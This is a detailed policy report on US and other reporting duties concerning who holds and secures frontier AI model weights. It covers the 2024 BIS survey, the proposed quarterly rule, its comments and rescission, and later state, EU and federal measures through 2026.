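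Companies had commercial reasons for secrecy too. At a U.S. House hearing in March 2024, a member of Congress complained that the order made developers hand over "highly sensitive proprietary data, like testing results". CCIA asked BIS to collect as little as possible and to include an explicit FOIA exemption in the rule. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked BIS to handle the answers securely, and OpenAI wanted BIS to use the answers only to ensure the continuous availability of safe and reliable AI. OpenAI's condition, read literally, might have ruled out a report meant mainly to inform the public.

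### The case for an aggregate report

Even if these arguments are right, BIS could have reported how many developers had adopted a given protection without naming them or describing how it worked. A thief could not have used a sentence such as "fewer than half of the developers limit copying of the weights to a short list of employees" to work out which company to attack or how to get in. RAND had already published its list of attack methods and reported gaps in leading developers' defenses, so an intelligence service would have learned little from a rough count.

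Other readers would have learned much more from the answers, because outsiders had no reliable way to find out whether developers were keeping their 2023 promise to restrict access to weights. Survey answers were better evidence than a company's blog post because a company official had to certify them. Congress could have used even a two-page summary to judge whether voluntary promises were enough.

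In its comment, METR suggested that BIS ask each developer for a checklist of the measures it had and had not adopted from each of RAND's five security levels. METR proposed this for the confidential answers, but checklists are also easy to add up. BIS could have reported, for example, that six of nine developers had every SL2 measure in place and two had every SL3 measure.

The main difficulty in publishing the results is the small number of developers. BIS normally protects companies by combining their answers, which works well with hundreds of replies. If only two companies had answered the AI survey, each could have subtracted its own answer from the total to find the other's. If five had answered and BIS had reported that one did not encrypt its stored weights, a foreign intelligence service would have had a one-in-five chance of picking the easiest target, and it could have tried all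 five.

BIS could have reduced this risk by waiting a year, using broad categories, or reporting only on protections that most developers already had. It could also have given companies time to fix a serious weakness before mentioning it. With these precautions, a short public report would probably have been worth the risk if there were nine or ten respondents. If there were only three or four, BIS would have had good reason to publish almost nothing about weights, but it could still have disclosed how many companies it questioned and whether they all answered.

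## The proposed rule for quarterly reports

The January 2024 survey collected companies' answers only once. A developer that moved its model's weights to a new cloud provider that March would not have had to update its answers, and a company that BIS had not identified as a developer would not have received the survey. The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", so BIS had to either keep sending surveys or write a rule requiring companies to report without being surveyed.

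The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its proposed rule on 9 September 2024, two days before formal publication. The rule would have added a new section, 15 CFR 702.7, to the bureau's survey regulations. As the law firm Winston & Strawn (2024) explained, the existing regulations required no reports until BIS issued a survey. Under the new section, an American developer above the thresholds would have had to report without being asked, even if BIS had never heard of it.

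### The procedure

The proposed text, in the Federal Register (2024), had five steps:

1. A company emails BIS on the next quarterly date (15 April, 15 July, 15 October or 15 January) if it is carrying out an "applicable activity" or plans to within six months. The activities are training runs above the threshold and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large enough cluster. The email lists the activities planned for the next six months.
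2. BIS sends the company questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer them.
3. If the notification or the answers are incomplete, BIS returns them and the company has 14 days to resubmit. BIS can repeat this until the submission is complete.
4. If BIS needs an answer clarified, the company has seven days to reply and can ask for more time.
5. A company with no further activities must email a statement to that effect each quarter. After seven such statements in a row it can stop, until it has something new to report.

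BIS set deadlines for companies at every step but none for itself. It also did not explain why it wanted seven statements. The statements and the last notification of an activity together cover eight quarters, so BIS may have wanted to stay in touch with each developer for two years.

The notice was inconsistent about whether companies had to report past activities. According to its explanatory part, companies would report what they had done during the quarter as well as their plans for the following six months, but the text of the rule covered only planned activities. For example, a company with a large enough cluster might decide on a training run on 20 April and finish it well before the notification due on 15 July. That notification would have included the run under the explanation, but the company could have argued from the text of the rule that it had nothing to report.

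Mozilla (2024), the organization behind the Firefox browser, asked when a project counts as "planned", a word BIS did not define. A startup might have an early idea for a large model but no money to train it, and might not think to tell the government. BIS did define "knowledge", although the rule's requirements do not use that word.

### One company's calendar

Suppose the rule had taken effect in early 2025. Larkfield, the invented company from the earlier examples, plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations from 1 September to 30 November 2025. BIS sends its questions a week after each notification.

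| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | Larkfield notifies BIS of the run; the notification covers plans until 15 October |
| 22 April | BIS sends its questions |
| 22 May | Deadline for Larkfield's answers |
| 2 June | BIS returns an incomplete answer |
| 16 June | Deadline for the corrected answer |
| 23 June | BIS asks for a clarification |
| 30 June | Deadline for the clarification |
| 15 July | Second notification, covering plans until 15 January 2026 |
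| 15 October | Third notification, with the run under way |
| 21 November | Deadline for the third set of answers |
| 30 November | The run ends |
| 15 January 2026 | First statement of no activity |
| 15 July 2027 | Seventh statement, after which Larkfield can stop |

The first round takes 76 of the 91 days between notifications, so Larkfield has about two weeks left before the next notification is due. If it decides in March 2026 to start another run that June, it has to notify BIS on 15 April 2026, and the count of seven restarts after its last notification of that run.

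### Where weights entered the procedure

BIS's questions, the second step in the process, had to cover the ownership and possession of weights and the measures that protected them. The quarterly email that came first did not have to mention weights. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) pointed out that the questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, which gave BIS very broad power to ask for information.

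BIS never published the wording of these questions, so outsiders could comment on the procedure in 2024 but could not judge how much the government would learn about any company's weights. CCIA, the computer industry association, wanted BIS to develop a standard questionnaire through an open consultation and to consult again before changing it. That would have been a sensible way to settle, for example, what "possession" meant and whether checkpoints counted.

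Larkfield's calendar shows a more serious weakness in the rule. When Larkfield sends its third set of answers on 21 November, the model is still in training, so its final weights do not exist yet. By 15 January, training is over and Larkfield has no new plans, so it sends a statement of no activity. Under the rule's text, BIS sends questions only after a company notifies it of an applicable activity, so it might never ask who holds the finished weights or how Larkfield protects them.

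The explanatory part of the notice would have closed this gap, because under it Larkfield would have reported the end of the run in January 2026, giving BIS a reason to send questions. In the same part, BIS wrote that a company that no longer met the requirements could stop reporting only after seven reports of no "additions, updates, or changes" to its earlier information. That wording could cover a transfer of weights to another host. But the text of the rule covered only training a large model or obtaining a large cluster, not moving weights.

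The gap would have mattered more for a company that trained one powerful model and then spent two years selling it than for the largest developers, which usually have another big run planned and would have received questions every quarter. BIS could still have sent that company a separate survey under section 705, but the purpose of the rule was to make separate surveys unnecessary.

The explanation also included a promise that companies could report only changes since the 2024 survey, or submit a simple notice if there were none, but this promise was not in the text of the rule.

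Reporting only what has changed saves work, but it gives officials a complete picture only if the first report was complete. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Chaudhry recommended that each company's first report summarize all its existing safety and security measures and that later reports describe changes to them. For weights, this would have given BIS a baseline for every company, including those that had not received the survey.

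### How much work the reports would take

BIS estimated that the rule would take 5,000 hours a year "aggregated across all new respondents". If 15 companies reported, that would be about 333 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter. If five reported, it would be 1,000 hours each, compared with about 11 for an ordinary BIS survey.

Three business groups thought the figure was too low, though none offered its own estimate. SIIA, the software industry association, wrote in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) that, in its members' experience, such reports took considerably longer. CCIA wrote that the estimate "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which also asked its members, listed the staff who would have to contribute: the teams that run computing infrastructure, build models and test them, the business teams that forecast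 customers' demand for computing, and the lawyers who advise them.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favors stronger AI safety rules, took the opposite view. Its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) described the cost as minimal compared with that of training large models or running large clusters. The arithmetic supports this view. Even if BIS's figure was ten times too low, each of 15 companies would have needed about 3,300 hours a year, less than the work of two full-time employees, which a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can afford.

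The trade groups' better argument was that the reports would take up the time of the few people at a developer who can accurately describe where its weights are and how it protects them. Those people would otherwise be improving the protections. Asking precise questions and letting developers report only changes would have eased this problem more than a longer interval between reports.

The reports would also have created work for BIS. CCIA warned that the bureau would have to review large amounts of information quickly, and SIIA thought the volume might make the information less useful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI, supported the reports but noted that BIS would need security expertise to assess them.

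### Once a quarter, less often or at once

SIIA and CCIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber of Commerce wanted them once a year. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer BIS's questions instead of 30. All three were unsure whether a company would have to keep reporting a model or cluster that it had already reported and was still using. CCIA proposed that such a company simply confirm that the model or cluster was still in operation.

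The research and advocacy groups worried more about what could happen between reports. MIRI thought the quarterly schedule was generally appropriate and that reporting less than twice a year would be insufficient. It wanted companies to tell BIS promptly, for example within a business week, if they unexpectedly decided on a large training run. Otherwise, a developer might time a risky run to begin just after a report. MIRI also wanted the interval between reports to follow the typical length of large training runs, and to shrink if AI began to speed up research.

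Others proposed different triggers for an early report:

- the Future of Life Institute wanted notice of unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of their discovery;
- Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, wanted notice within five days of any major improvement with immediate implications for national defense;
- Encode Justice's *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from a youth group that campaigns on AI, would have let BIS ask questions during the two weeks before or after a new large run began, and the two weeks before a public release.

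As an example, Encode Justice cited press reports that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a new model, and that the team reassessed the model as unsafe after its release. Under a quarterly schedule, the group wrote, BIS might have learned of this as much as two and a half months later.

These proposals mainly concerned new capabilities, but the delay would have been just as serious for a theft. Suppose that on 23 May 2025, the day after Larkfield sends its first answers, it discovers that someone has copied its weights. The rule did not require companies to report security incidents, so Larkfield could wait for BIS's next questions on 22 July and answer them by 21 August, 90 days after the discovery. Even then, BIS would learn of the theft only if it had asked a question that covered it.

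A thief can do a lot with a stolen model in 90 days, so prompt notice of a theft would have been more useful to the government than another routine report. BIS could have required detailed reports only every six months in exchange for notice within a few days of a theft, an unplanned training run or a major change in who held the weights. That would have addressed much of the trade groups' complaint and given officials better information about custody.

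### What commenters wanted BIS to ask about weights

MIRI gave BIS a detailed list of possible security questions. Like METR, it suggested that developers describe their security measures with reference to RAND's security levels. It also suggested that they explain who had access to the weights and to secret research methods. Other questions covered background checks, safeguards against insiders, and procedures to keep sensitive technology from reaching foreign organizations when employees left. MIRI also wanted developers to report recent security incidents and "near-misses", such as attempts at unauthorized access.

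The question about near-misses was probably the most valuable. A developer can give an impressive description of protections that nobody has ever tried to get past. BIS would learn more about how the protections worked in practice from an account of an intruder who reached the storage system before anyone noticed. The company might be reluctant to write such an embarrassing account, even in a confidential report.

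MIRI also wanted to add the security of computing clusters to BIS's list of topics. Its questions covered staff access to the hardware, ways to detect unusual activity, and how quickly the operator could shut the cluster down. Answers from cloud companies would have helped officials check a developer's account of the copies it kept on rented machines.

Three groups wanted BIS to hear from employees as well as companies. The Future of Life Institute proposed a confidential channel for workers, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed a voluntary channel that outside parties could also use. Palisade went furthest, suggesting that BIS interview employees from several teams at each developer every quarter, and that companies confirm that their confidentiality agreements did not stop staff from contacting BIS.

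Their main concern was that a company might hide or misjudge a model's dangerous abilities, but the same channel could also expose a false answer about custody. An engineer at Larkfield might know that a colleague kept a checkpoint on a personal laptop, although the company had reported that no such copies existed. The proposed rule included no routine check of companies' answers, so reports from staff would have been an easy way to catch some errors.

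SIIA wanted BIS to ask for much less, and only for records "narrowly tailored" to national defense. Mozilla wanted it to ask for more, including about training data and tests for bias, so that the answers could inform later government work on AI's effects on the economy and society. SIIA's approach was safer for BIS, because questions about bias would have strengthened the objection that BIS was reading the Defense Production Act too broadly.

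The law firm Skadden (2024) advised that the government could use companies' answers to inform export controls or other limits on foreign access to dual-use models. A developer with weights in several countries might therefore have worried that listing the locations honestly would lead to new restrictions.

Mozilla also described an American who contributes to a large open-source project in their spare time, without knowing who started it or controlling its plans, and then sees it cross the threshold. The rule applied to individuals only if they conducted a training run or obtained a cluster, so someone who just contributed code probably would not have had to report. Mozilla was right that a volunteer should not need a lawyer to find out whether they have to report. It also noted that BIS had written its discussion of cybersecurity with private code in mind, and asked how that discussion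 applied to projects whose weights were public.

### The security of the reports

BIS asked commenters how to protect the reports. The proposed text gave an email address for the quarterly notifications and left the method for answering BIS's questions to later instructions. BIS could therefore have chosen a safer channel for the answers describing weight security. The notifications were also worth protecting, because they alone would have shown a reader, up to six months in advance, when each developer expected to train a new model worth stealing.

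Quarterly reports, like the 2024 survey answers, would have put descriptions of several companies' defenses in one place, but they would have been a better target for attackers. A description becomes less useful to an attacker as the company changes its defenses, but regular updates would have kept it current. By comparing two reports from the same company, an attacker could also have seen which weaknesses the company had not fixed.

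Any of three alternatives to email would have better protected reports on their way to BIS. METR proposed end-to-end encryption, and the Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. SIIA pointed to an existing government model, the website where software suppliers submit security statements to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

None of them protects a report once an official has opened and saved it. SIIA's proposal for isolated storage would have helped protect saved reports, and CCIA wanted the rule to set out the security procedures BIS would follow. The Chamber of Commerce and CCIA also asked for an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which would have prevented journalists and competitors from obtaining the reports through public records requests but would not have protected them from hackers.

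MIRI proposed sorting the information into three tiers. The highest would probably include the locations of weights, the details of cybersecurity measures, and secret research methods whose release could spread powerful AI. The middle tier would hold information for particular agencies or trusted partners, such as the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, which MIRI thought BIS should share with the AI Safety Institute. The lowest would hold general information that posed little risk. This would have let BIS share test results without also revealing where the weights were stored.

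MIRI also warned BIS not to treat the sensitivity of the information as a reason to accept insufficient reports. The trade groups, by contrast, wanted BIS to collect as little as possible.

BIS could have reduced the conflict by leaving the most dangerous details with the companies. Larkfield might have sent BIS a list of its copies, with the holder and security level of each, and kept the network diagrams and exact addresses in its own offices, where officials could have read them under section 705's inspection power. An intruder in BIS's files would still have learned that the Dublin copy was the least secure, but not how to reach it. This would have taken more of officials' time, but it was feasible with no more than 15 companies.

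Secrecy also put defenders at a disadvantage. Mozilla wanted BIS to share what it learned about threats and vulnerabilities with AI companies and open-source developers. IAPS wanted clear criteria for passing critical information to other bodies, and suggested that BIS might eventually act as a clearing house. The proposed rule had no procedure for issuing warnings that left out the names of the developers who had reported an attack. Such a warning could have helped other developers if, for example, three had each reported the same method of attack.

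### What became of the proposal

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. The proposal had no timetable for taking effect, although Skadden expected BIS to move quickly. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The last quarterly date in the proposed calendar before the revocation was 15 January, so companies could not have filed more than one round of notifications even if BIS had finished the rule that autumn.

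BIS appears never to have published a final rule or a notice of withdrawal under RIN 0694-AJ55, the proposal's number in the federal regulatory agenda. An online tracker of Federal Register documents still lists it as a proposed rule, with no final rule or effective date. A proposed rule is not binding, so no company had to send a quarterly notification or answer the questions about weights that would have followed.

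## The January 2025 rescission and the reporting duties that remain

Trump ended the reporting requirement on 20 January 2025 by signing Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order was the fifty-ninth on the list.

### The reasons for the revocation

Order 14148 opened with general reasons for revoking all the orders on its list. Trump accused the previous administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" and cited diversity programs, border policy and climate policy as examples. Its text mentioned AI only in the title of the revoked 2023 order, so it contains no argument against asking developers about their weights.

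Three days later Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which dealt only with AI. He described some existing policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and made it national policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". He also wanted AI systems free of ideological bias and "engineered social agendas".

The complaint about social agendas could apply to the sections of Biden's order on civil rights and discrimination, but it has little to do with who holds model weights. The complaint about barriers fits the reporting duties better, since compulsory reports take time, but the reports would not have delayed the training or release of a model.

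Reports on weights could even have served the new policy, since stolen models would help foreign competitors catch up. Trump could have kept only the clause on weights, and he gave no reason in either order for not doing so.

### The review of earlier actions

Trump told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council in Order 14148 to review everything agencies had done under the 78 revoked documents. Order 14179 set up a separate review for AI, in which Trump's science adviser, special adviser for AI and crypto, and national security adviser had to look for any action under Biden's order that was, or might be, an obstacle to American dominance in AI.

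Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If an agency could not finish immediately, it had to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed.

This gave BIS little to undo, because the January 2024 survey was over and the rule for quarterly reports was still a proposal. In the review, BIS could have excused a developer that still owed it a corrected survey answer, but no such case is publicly known.

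A third review concerned secret and diplomatic policy. Order 14148 gave the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. One of those memoranda, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024), dealt directly with the theft of AI. It warned that foreign states "almost certainly" wanted to obtain and reuse American AI, and listed the methods such states had used before to acquire American research, including research collaborations, investments, insiders and cyber espionage.

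Biden had assigned work to the government's own staff in the memorandum. Intelligence officials had 90 days, until 22 January 2025, to recommend changes to their priorities to help them notice more threats to American AI. They had 180 days, until 22 April, to identify the points in the AI supply chain that a foreign power could most plausibly disrupt or compromise. The committee that reviews foreign investments was to consider, where appropriate, whether a deal would give a foreign party access to "critical technical artifacts", a term that includes model weights.

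None of this required a developer to file a report. It could still have helped officials judge the developers' answers to BIS, because knowing who is trying to get past a company's defenses makes those defenses easier to assess. Both deadlines fell after Trump took office, so the new administration decided how much of the work to finish.

### What ended and what survived

The revocation removed the instruction for the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports on training, weights and safety tests, and to keep the computing thresholds up to date. Developers no longer had to expect a continuing duty to tell the government when a new company received a copy of their weights.

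The legal power behind the instruction remained in force. Both of Trump's orders include a standard clause that preserves the authority that the law grants to departments and agencies. That includes the power in section 705 of the Defense Production Act, and Trump did not revoke the 2012 order that delegated this power to Commerce. BIS could therefore have sent developers a new survey about weights on 21 January 2025, and it can do so as long as the Act remains in effect.

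A developer that received a second survey might object that BIS already had adequate data from 2024. BIS could reply that those answers were out of date, since the developer had trained new models and probably moved its old ones.

The other half of section 4.2, on foreign customers of American cloud companies, relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Barack Obama declared in 2015. In March 2025, Trump told Congress in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) that this emergency "remains in effect". A President who wanted to question cloud companies would still have that legal basis.

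### The answers BIS already held

BIS has apparently never announced what it did with the survey answers. Neither of Trump's orders required it to delete them or return them to the companies. The reviews covered "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions", and a company's completed questionnaire is hard to fit into any of those categories.

The answers probably still exist, because federal agencies may destroy records only under schedules that the National Archives has approved, even after a change of President.

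The reports also remained confidential, because the ban on disclosing them never depended on Biden's order. If Congress let the Defense Production Act lapse, lawyers could argue about whether the ban had also lapsed, but a separate criminal statute, the Trade Secrets Act, would still prohibit federal employees from disclosing a company's trade secrets without legal authority.

By December 2026 the answers were almost three years old. A list of where a developer kept a model in early 2024 would now be of little use to a thief, because the developer has probably retired that model. An account of how the company manages its encryption keys, or which of its offices have weak access controls, could stay accurate for longer. BIS therefore still has to protect the files, even though officials can no longer rely on them to judge the companies' current security.

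### The export rule on weights

A week before Trump took office, BIS had also tried to control model weights through an export rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025. The rule required licenses to send advanced AI chips abroad and, for the first time, the weights of certain models.

Export regulations sort goods and technology into numbered categories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* created a new category, 4E091, for the weights of advanced AI models, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The category covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, but excluded models whose developers had published the weights. The rule also applied to some weights produced outside the United States.

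Unlike Biden's order, the rule tied permission to security. BIS offered exceptions from the license requirement to companies that adopted certain security measures, and it set conditions for storing advanced models in countries where it saw a higher risk that they would end up in the wrong hands. A developer with weak protections could have lost the right to store its model in such a country.

However, the rule would have given BIS only limited information about custody. Larkfield, the invented company from the earlier examples, keeps its master copy in Ohio, 30 checkpoints on its researchers' storage system, and copies in Virginia and Oregon. BIS would have learned nothing about these because they all stay inside the United States. The copy for Larkfield's Dublin subsidiary does leave the country, but the company might not have needed a license for it either, because BIS had written an exception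 for certain allies, including Ireland.

Companies never had to comply with the weight control. The main compliance date was 15 May 2025, according to GAO, Congress's auditor, but BIS announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) reports that the text then stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations while BIS declined to enforce it.

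That period lasted about 18 months. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that formally rescinded the old one and noted that the government had never enforced it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that category 4E091 is gone.

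The November rule controls computing power instead. Exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the data center will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. (The rule uses the term "SI" throughout because Trump had ordered agencies in September to call AI "Super Intelligence", as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.)

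"Large" means a total processing performance above 12 million, which is chip speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 of them, compared with 100,000 for a reportable cluster under Biden's order. Data centers and chip exporters have to investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers, but not whose model weights are on the machines. These checks recover some of the information Biden wanted about cloud companies' foreign customers, but only where American chips cross a border.

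### California's law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is now the main American law on the subject. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

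Each of these large developers must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must cover, among other subjects, the cybersecurity practices that secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

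The developer doesn't have to identify who owns or holds the weights. Larkfield could write that it encrypts its unreleased weights, limits access to staff who need it, and requires two people to approve every copy. That would probably satisfy the law without telling readers about Dublin or the 30 checkpoints. The developer may also redact passages to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it describes the kind of material it removed and keeps the full version for five years.

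Clause (B) of Biden's order only required a description, whereas California's law requires developers to do what their frameworks promise. If Larkfield let a single engineer copy its weights without the second approval, the state's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer is carrying out its framework.

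A company that can be fined for breaking the promises in its public framework has a reason to promise little. For example, a promise to use "industry-standard encryption" is harder to break than a promise to keep every copy of the weights in four buildings. A confidential questionnaire partly avoids this problem because officials choose the questions and neither competitors nor thieves can read the answers. But anyone, including investors, journalists and BIS officials, can compare a public framework with last year's version.

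California also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Copying or altering a model's weights without permission counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer might therefore have nothing to report under that definition if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and kept them for its own research.

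The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymized summary of them each year. BIS had no such duty for its survey. SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations of the law or serious dangers. An engineer in that role who knew that Larkfield's framework was false could therefore go to the attorney general with some protection against retaliation.

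### New York's law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the 2026 amendments brought it close to California's law. As in California, large developers will have to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights.

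The differences concern supervision more than weights. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in New York and has long experience with cybersecurity rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Large developers must also file a statement with that office that includes information about their owners. Clause (B) required companies to report who owned the weights, but they could apparently do so without naming their shareholders. New York's office, by contrast, will learn who owns the company but not which other companies have rights over the model.

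### The European code

The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission enforces for general-purpose models, also applies to American developers that sell their models in Europe. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Many of the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 operations could therefore fall under the European rules even though Biden's would not have covered them.

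Developers can use the code of practice to show that they meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that deals with weights, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign the code still has to comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

A signatory has to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model before releasing it in the EU. The report names the kinds of attackers the developer means to stop and describes its security measures and how they would stop those attackers. It also compares the measures with international standards or other guidance. The code gives RAND's study of model weights as an example, which contains the five-level scale that METR and MIRI had recommended to BIS in 2024.

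The code's security measures are also more specific than anything in the American laws. They include strong encryption of stored weights, monitoring of access on every device that holds them, and a limit on where the weights may be decrypted. Of the requirements in any current system, the internal register of devices and locations, which ASIS International described, comes closest to a full account of possession. Larkfield would have to list the Ohio master copy, the checkpoints of any unreleased model, and the server in Dublin.

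The developer keeps that register itself, but the Commission can demand documents and information from it under the AI Act. Its enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for a false or incomplete answer. If Larkfield had annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $10,000 for refusing a BIS survey.

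Signatories must also report serious incidents, which the code expressly defines to include the theft of weights. A developer must send a first report within five days of learning of such a theft, even if no one has been hurt.

The US government does not automatically receive the reports. The AI Office must protect confidential business information, and developers publish only summaries, from which they may remove sensitive details. An American official could ask Larkfield for its European report to learn how it guarded its weights, but Larkfield could decline unless BIS used its powers under section 705.

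### Executive Order 14409

Trump returned to the subject on 2 June 2026 with the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which made it national policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". The order deals mainly with government networks and cyberattacks that use AI, but in one section Trump asks developers to cooperate with the government before releasing their strongest models.

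The process begins with a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks or defend against them. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer that joins the program can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

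Developers may decline to take part. Trump expressly ruled out using this section of the order to create a mandatory license or permit for new models. The order also does not mention model weights or require a participant to describe how it protects them.

The order does refer to security, but for the government's access, which developers provide subject to requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insiders. This reverses the position under Biden's order, in which the government asked how companies protected their models. The order does not specify what "access" means. If officials use the model through an interface, the developer keeps the only copy. If they receive the weights, for instance to test the model on a classified network, the government also holds a copy, and its security matters as much as the developer's.

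The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says a voluntary system could have gaps if major developers stay out or the government defines covered models narrowly. It says participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results. It also warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target, a risk commenters had also raised about BIS's reports.

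Choosing models by their capabilities avoids the problem with the 10^26 threshold, but the test covers only cyber capabilities. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects comments from researchers who wanted the test to also cover biological and other weapons and AI's ability to speed up AI research.

O'Brien also urged the NSA to consider models that developers never intend to release. This is probably the most important gap for the custody of weights, because developers use their strongest models internally first, and sometimes only internally, so a thief may want those weights most. A process built around the weeks before release could miss them. Biden's order applied once a developer planned to train a model, whether or not the developer would ever sell it.

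Three days after the order, Trump signed a related national security memorandum, NSPM-11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with companies on the security of data centers and advanced AI, which could include sharing information, joint testing and technical help. An NSA specialist who helps a developer find security weaknesses might learn more than BIS could from a questionnaire. But developers decide whether to seek that help and what to show the specialist.

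### The lawsuit over the framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline but did not publish it. On 3 August 2026 a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but declined to describe its contents, although it was not classified. Selected AI companies had seen it.

On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text from BIS, the Treasury, the White House science office and the Office of the National Cyber Director. When it had received no records by 1 September, it sued all four in the federal court in Washington.

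The group wants the framework, the names of the participating companies, the terms on which they take part, and the criteria for giving anyone early access to a model. It does not ask for the classified tests or thresholds. A requirement about weights would most likely appear in the terms of participation. For example, the government could have asked each company to describe its security before officials agreed on which partners would receive a model. Until the terms are public, outsiders can say only that the order itself contains no such requirement.

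Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot oversee a program whose terms it has not seen, and that companies outside the program cannot know what they are missing. These arguments are stronger against the 2026 program than they would have been against BIS's survey. BIS kept companies' answers secret, but anyone could read the order's requirements and comment on the proposed rule, whereas the government kept the 2026 program's rules secret too.

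### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Between the order and the framework, Commerce used a far stronger power against a single company. On 12 June 2026, BIS sent Anthropic a directive about two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, Anthropic suspended access to both worldwide within ninety minutes. The government then allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June BIS lifted its controls on both models.

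BIS relied on export law. A company usually exports an item by sending it, or the technology behind it, to another country. A customer in France who uses Claude receives no weights, but BIS treated providing access to the model as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called this novel. It wrote that if the controlled items were the models themselves, rather than their weights or source code, Commerce had never before controlled a model in this way.

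The abandoned Diffusion Rule of January 2025 therefore controlled the export of weights, while the June directive controlled service to customers. Under the Diffusion Rule, Anthropic could have served a French customer from a data center in Virginia without exporting any weights, but would have had to consider the rule before copying the weights to a server in Paris. The June directive restricted serving that customer even from Virginia.

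As publicly described, the directive restricted access but did not require Anthropic to disclose who held the weights or how it protected them. Anthropic could comply by switching off a service, without moving or deleting any copy of the weights. Such a directive would have no effect on a stolen copy. The government showed in June that it could, within hours, stop a leading developer from selling a model, but it learned nothing new about whether anyone else could already run that model.

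### Proposals in Congress

Three proposals in Congress could create new federal duties: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law by early December 2026, so none yet requires developers to report on their weights. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news publication Transformer, all three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

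A power to evaluate a model does not require anyone to report who holds it, and an evaluator can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks without knowing how many copies exist. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could check a developer's account of its security against its actual systems. Neither Biden's order nor California's law provides for this. Whether the evaluators made such checks would depend on the tasks Congress or the regulator gave them.

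### The remaining duties compared with Biden's requirement

The table sets the revoked requirement beside the instruments that exist now.

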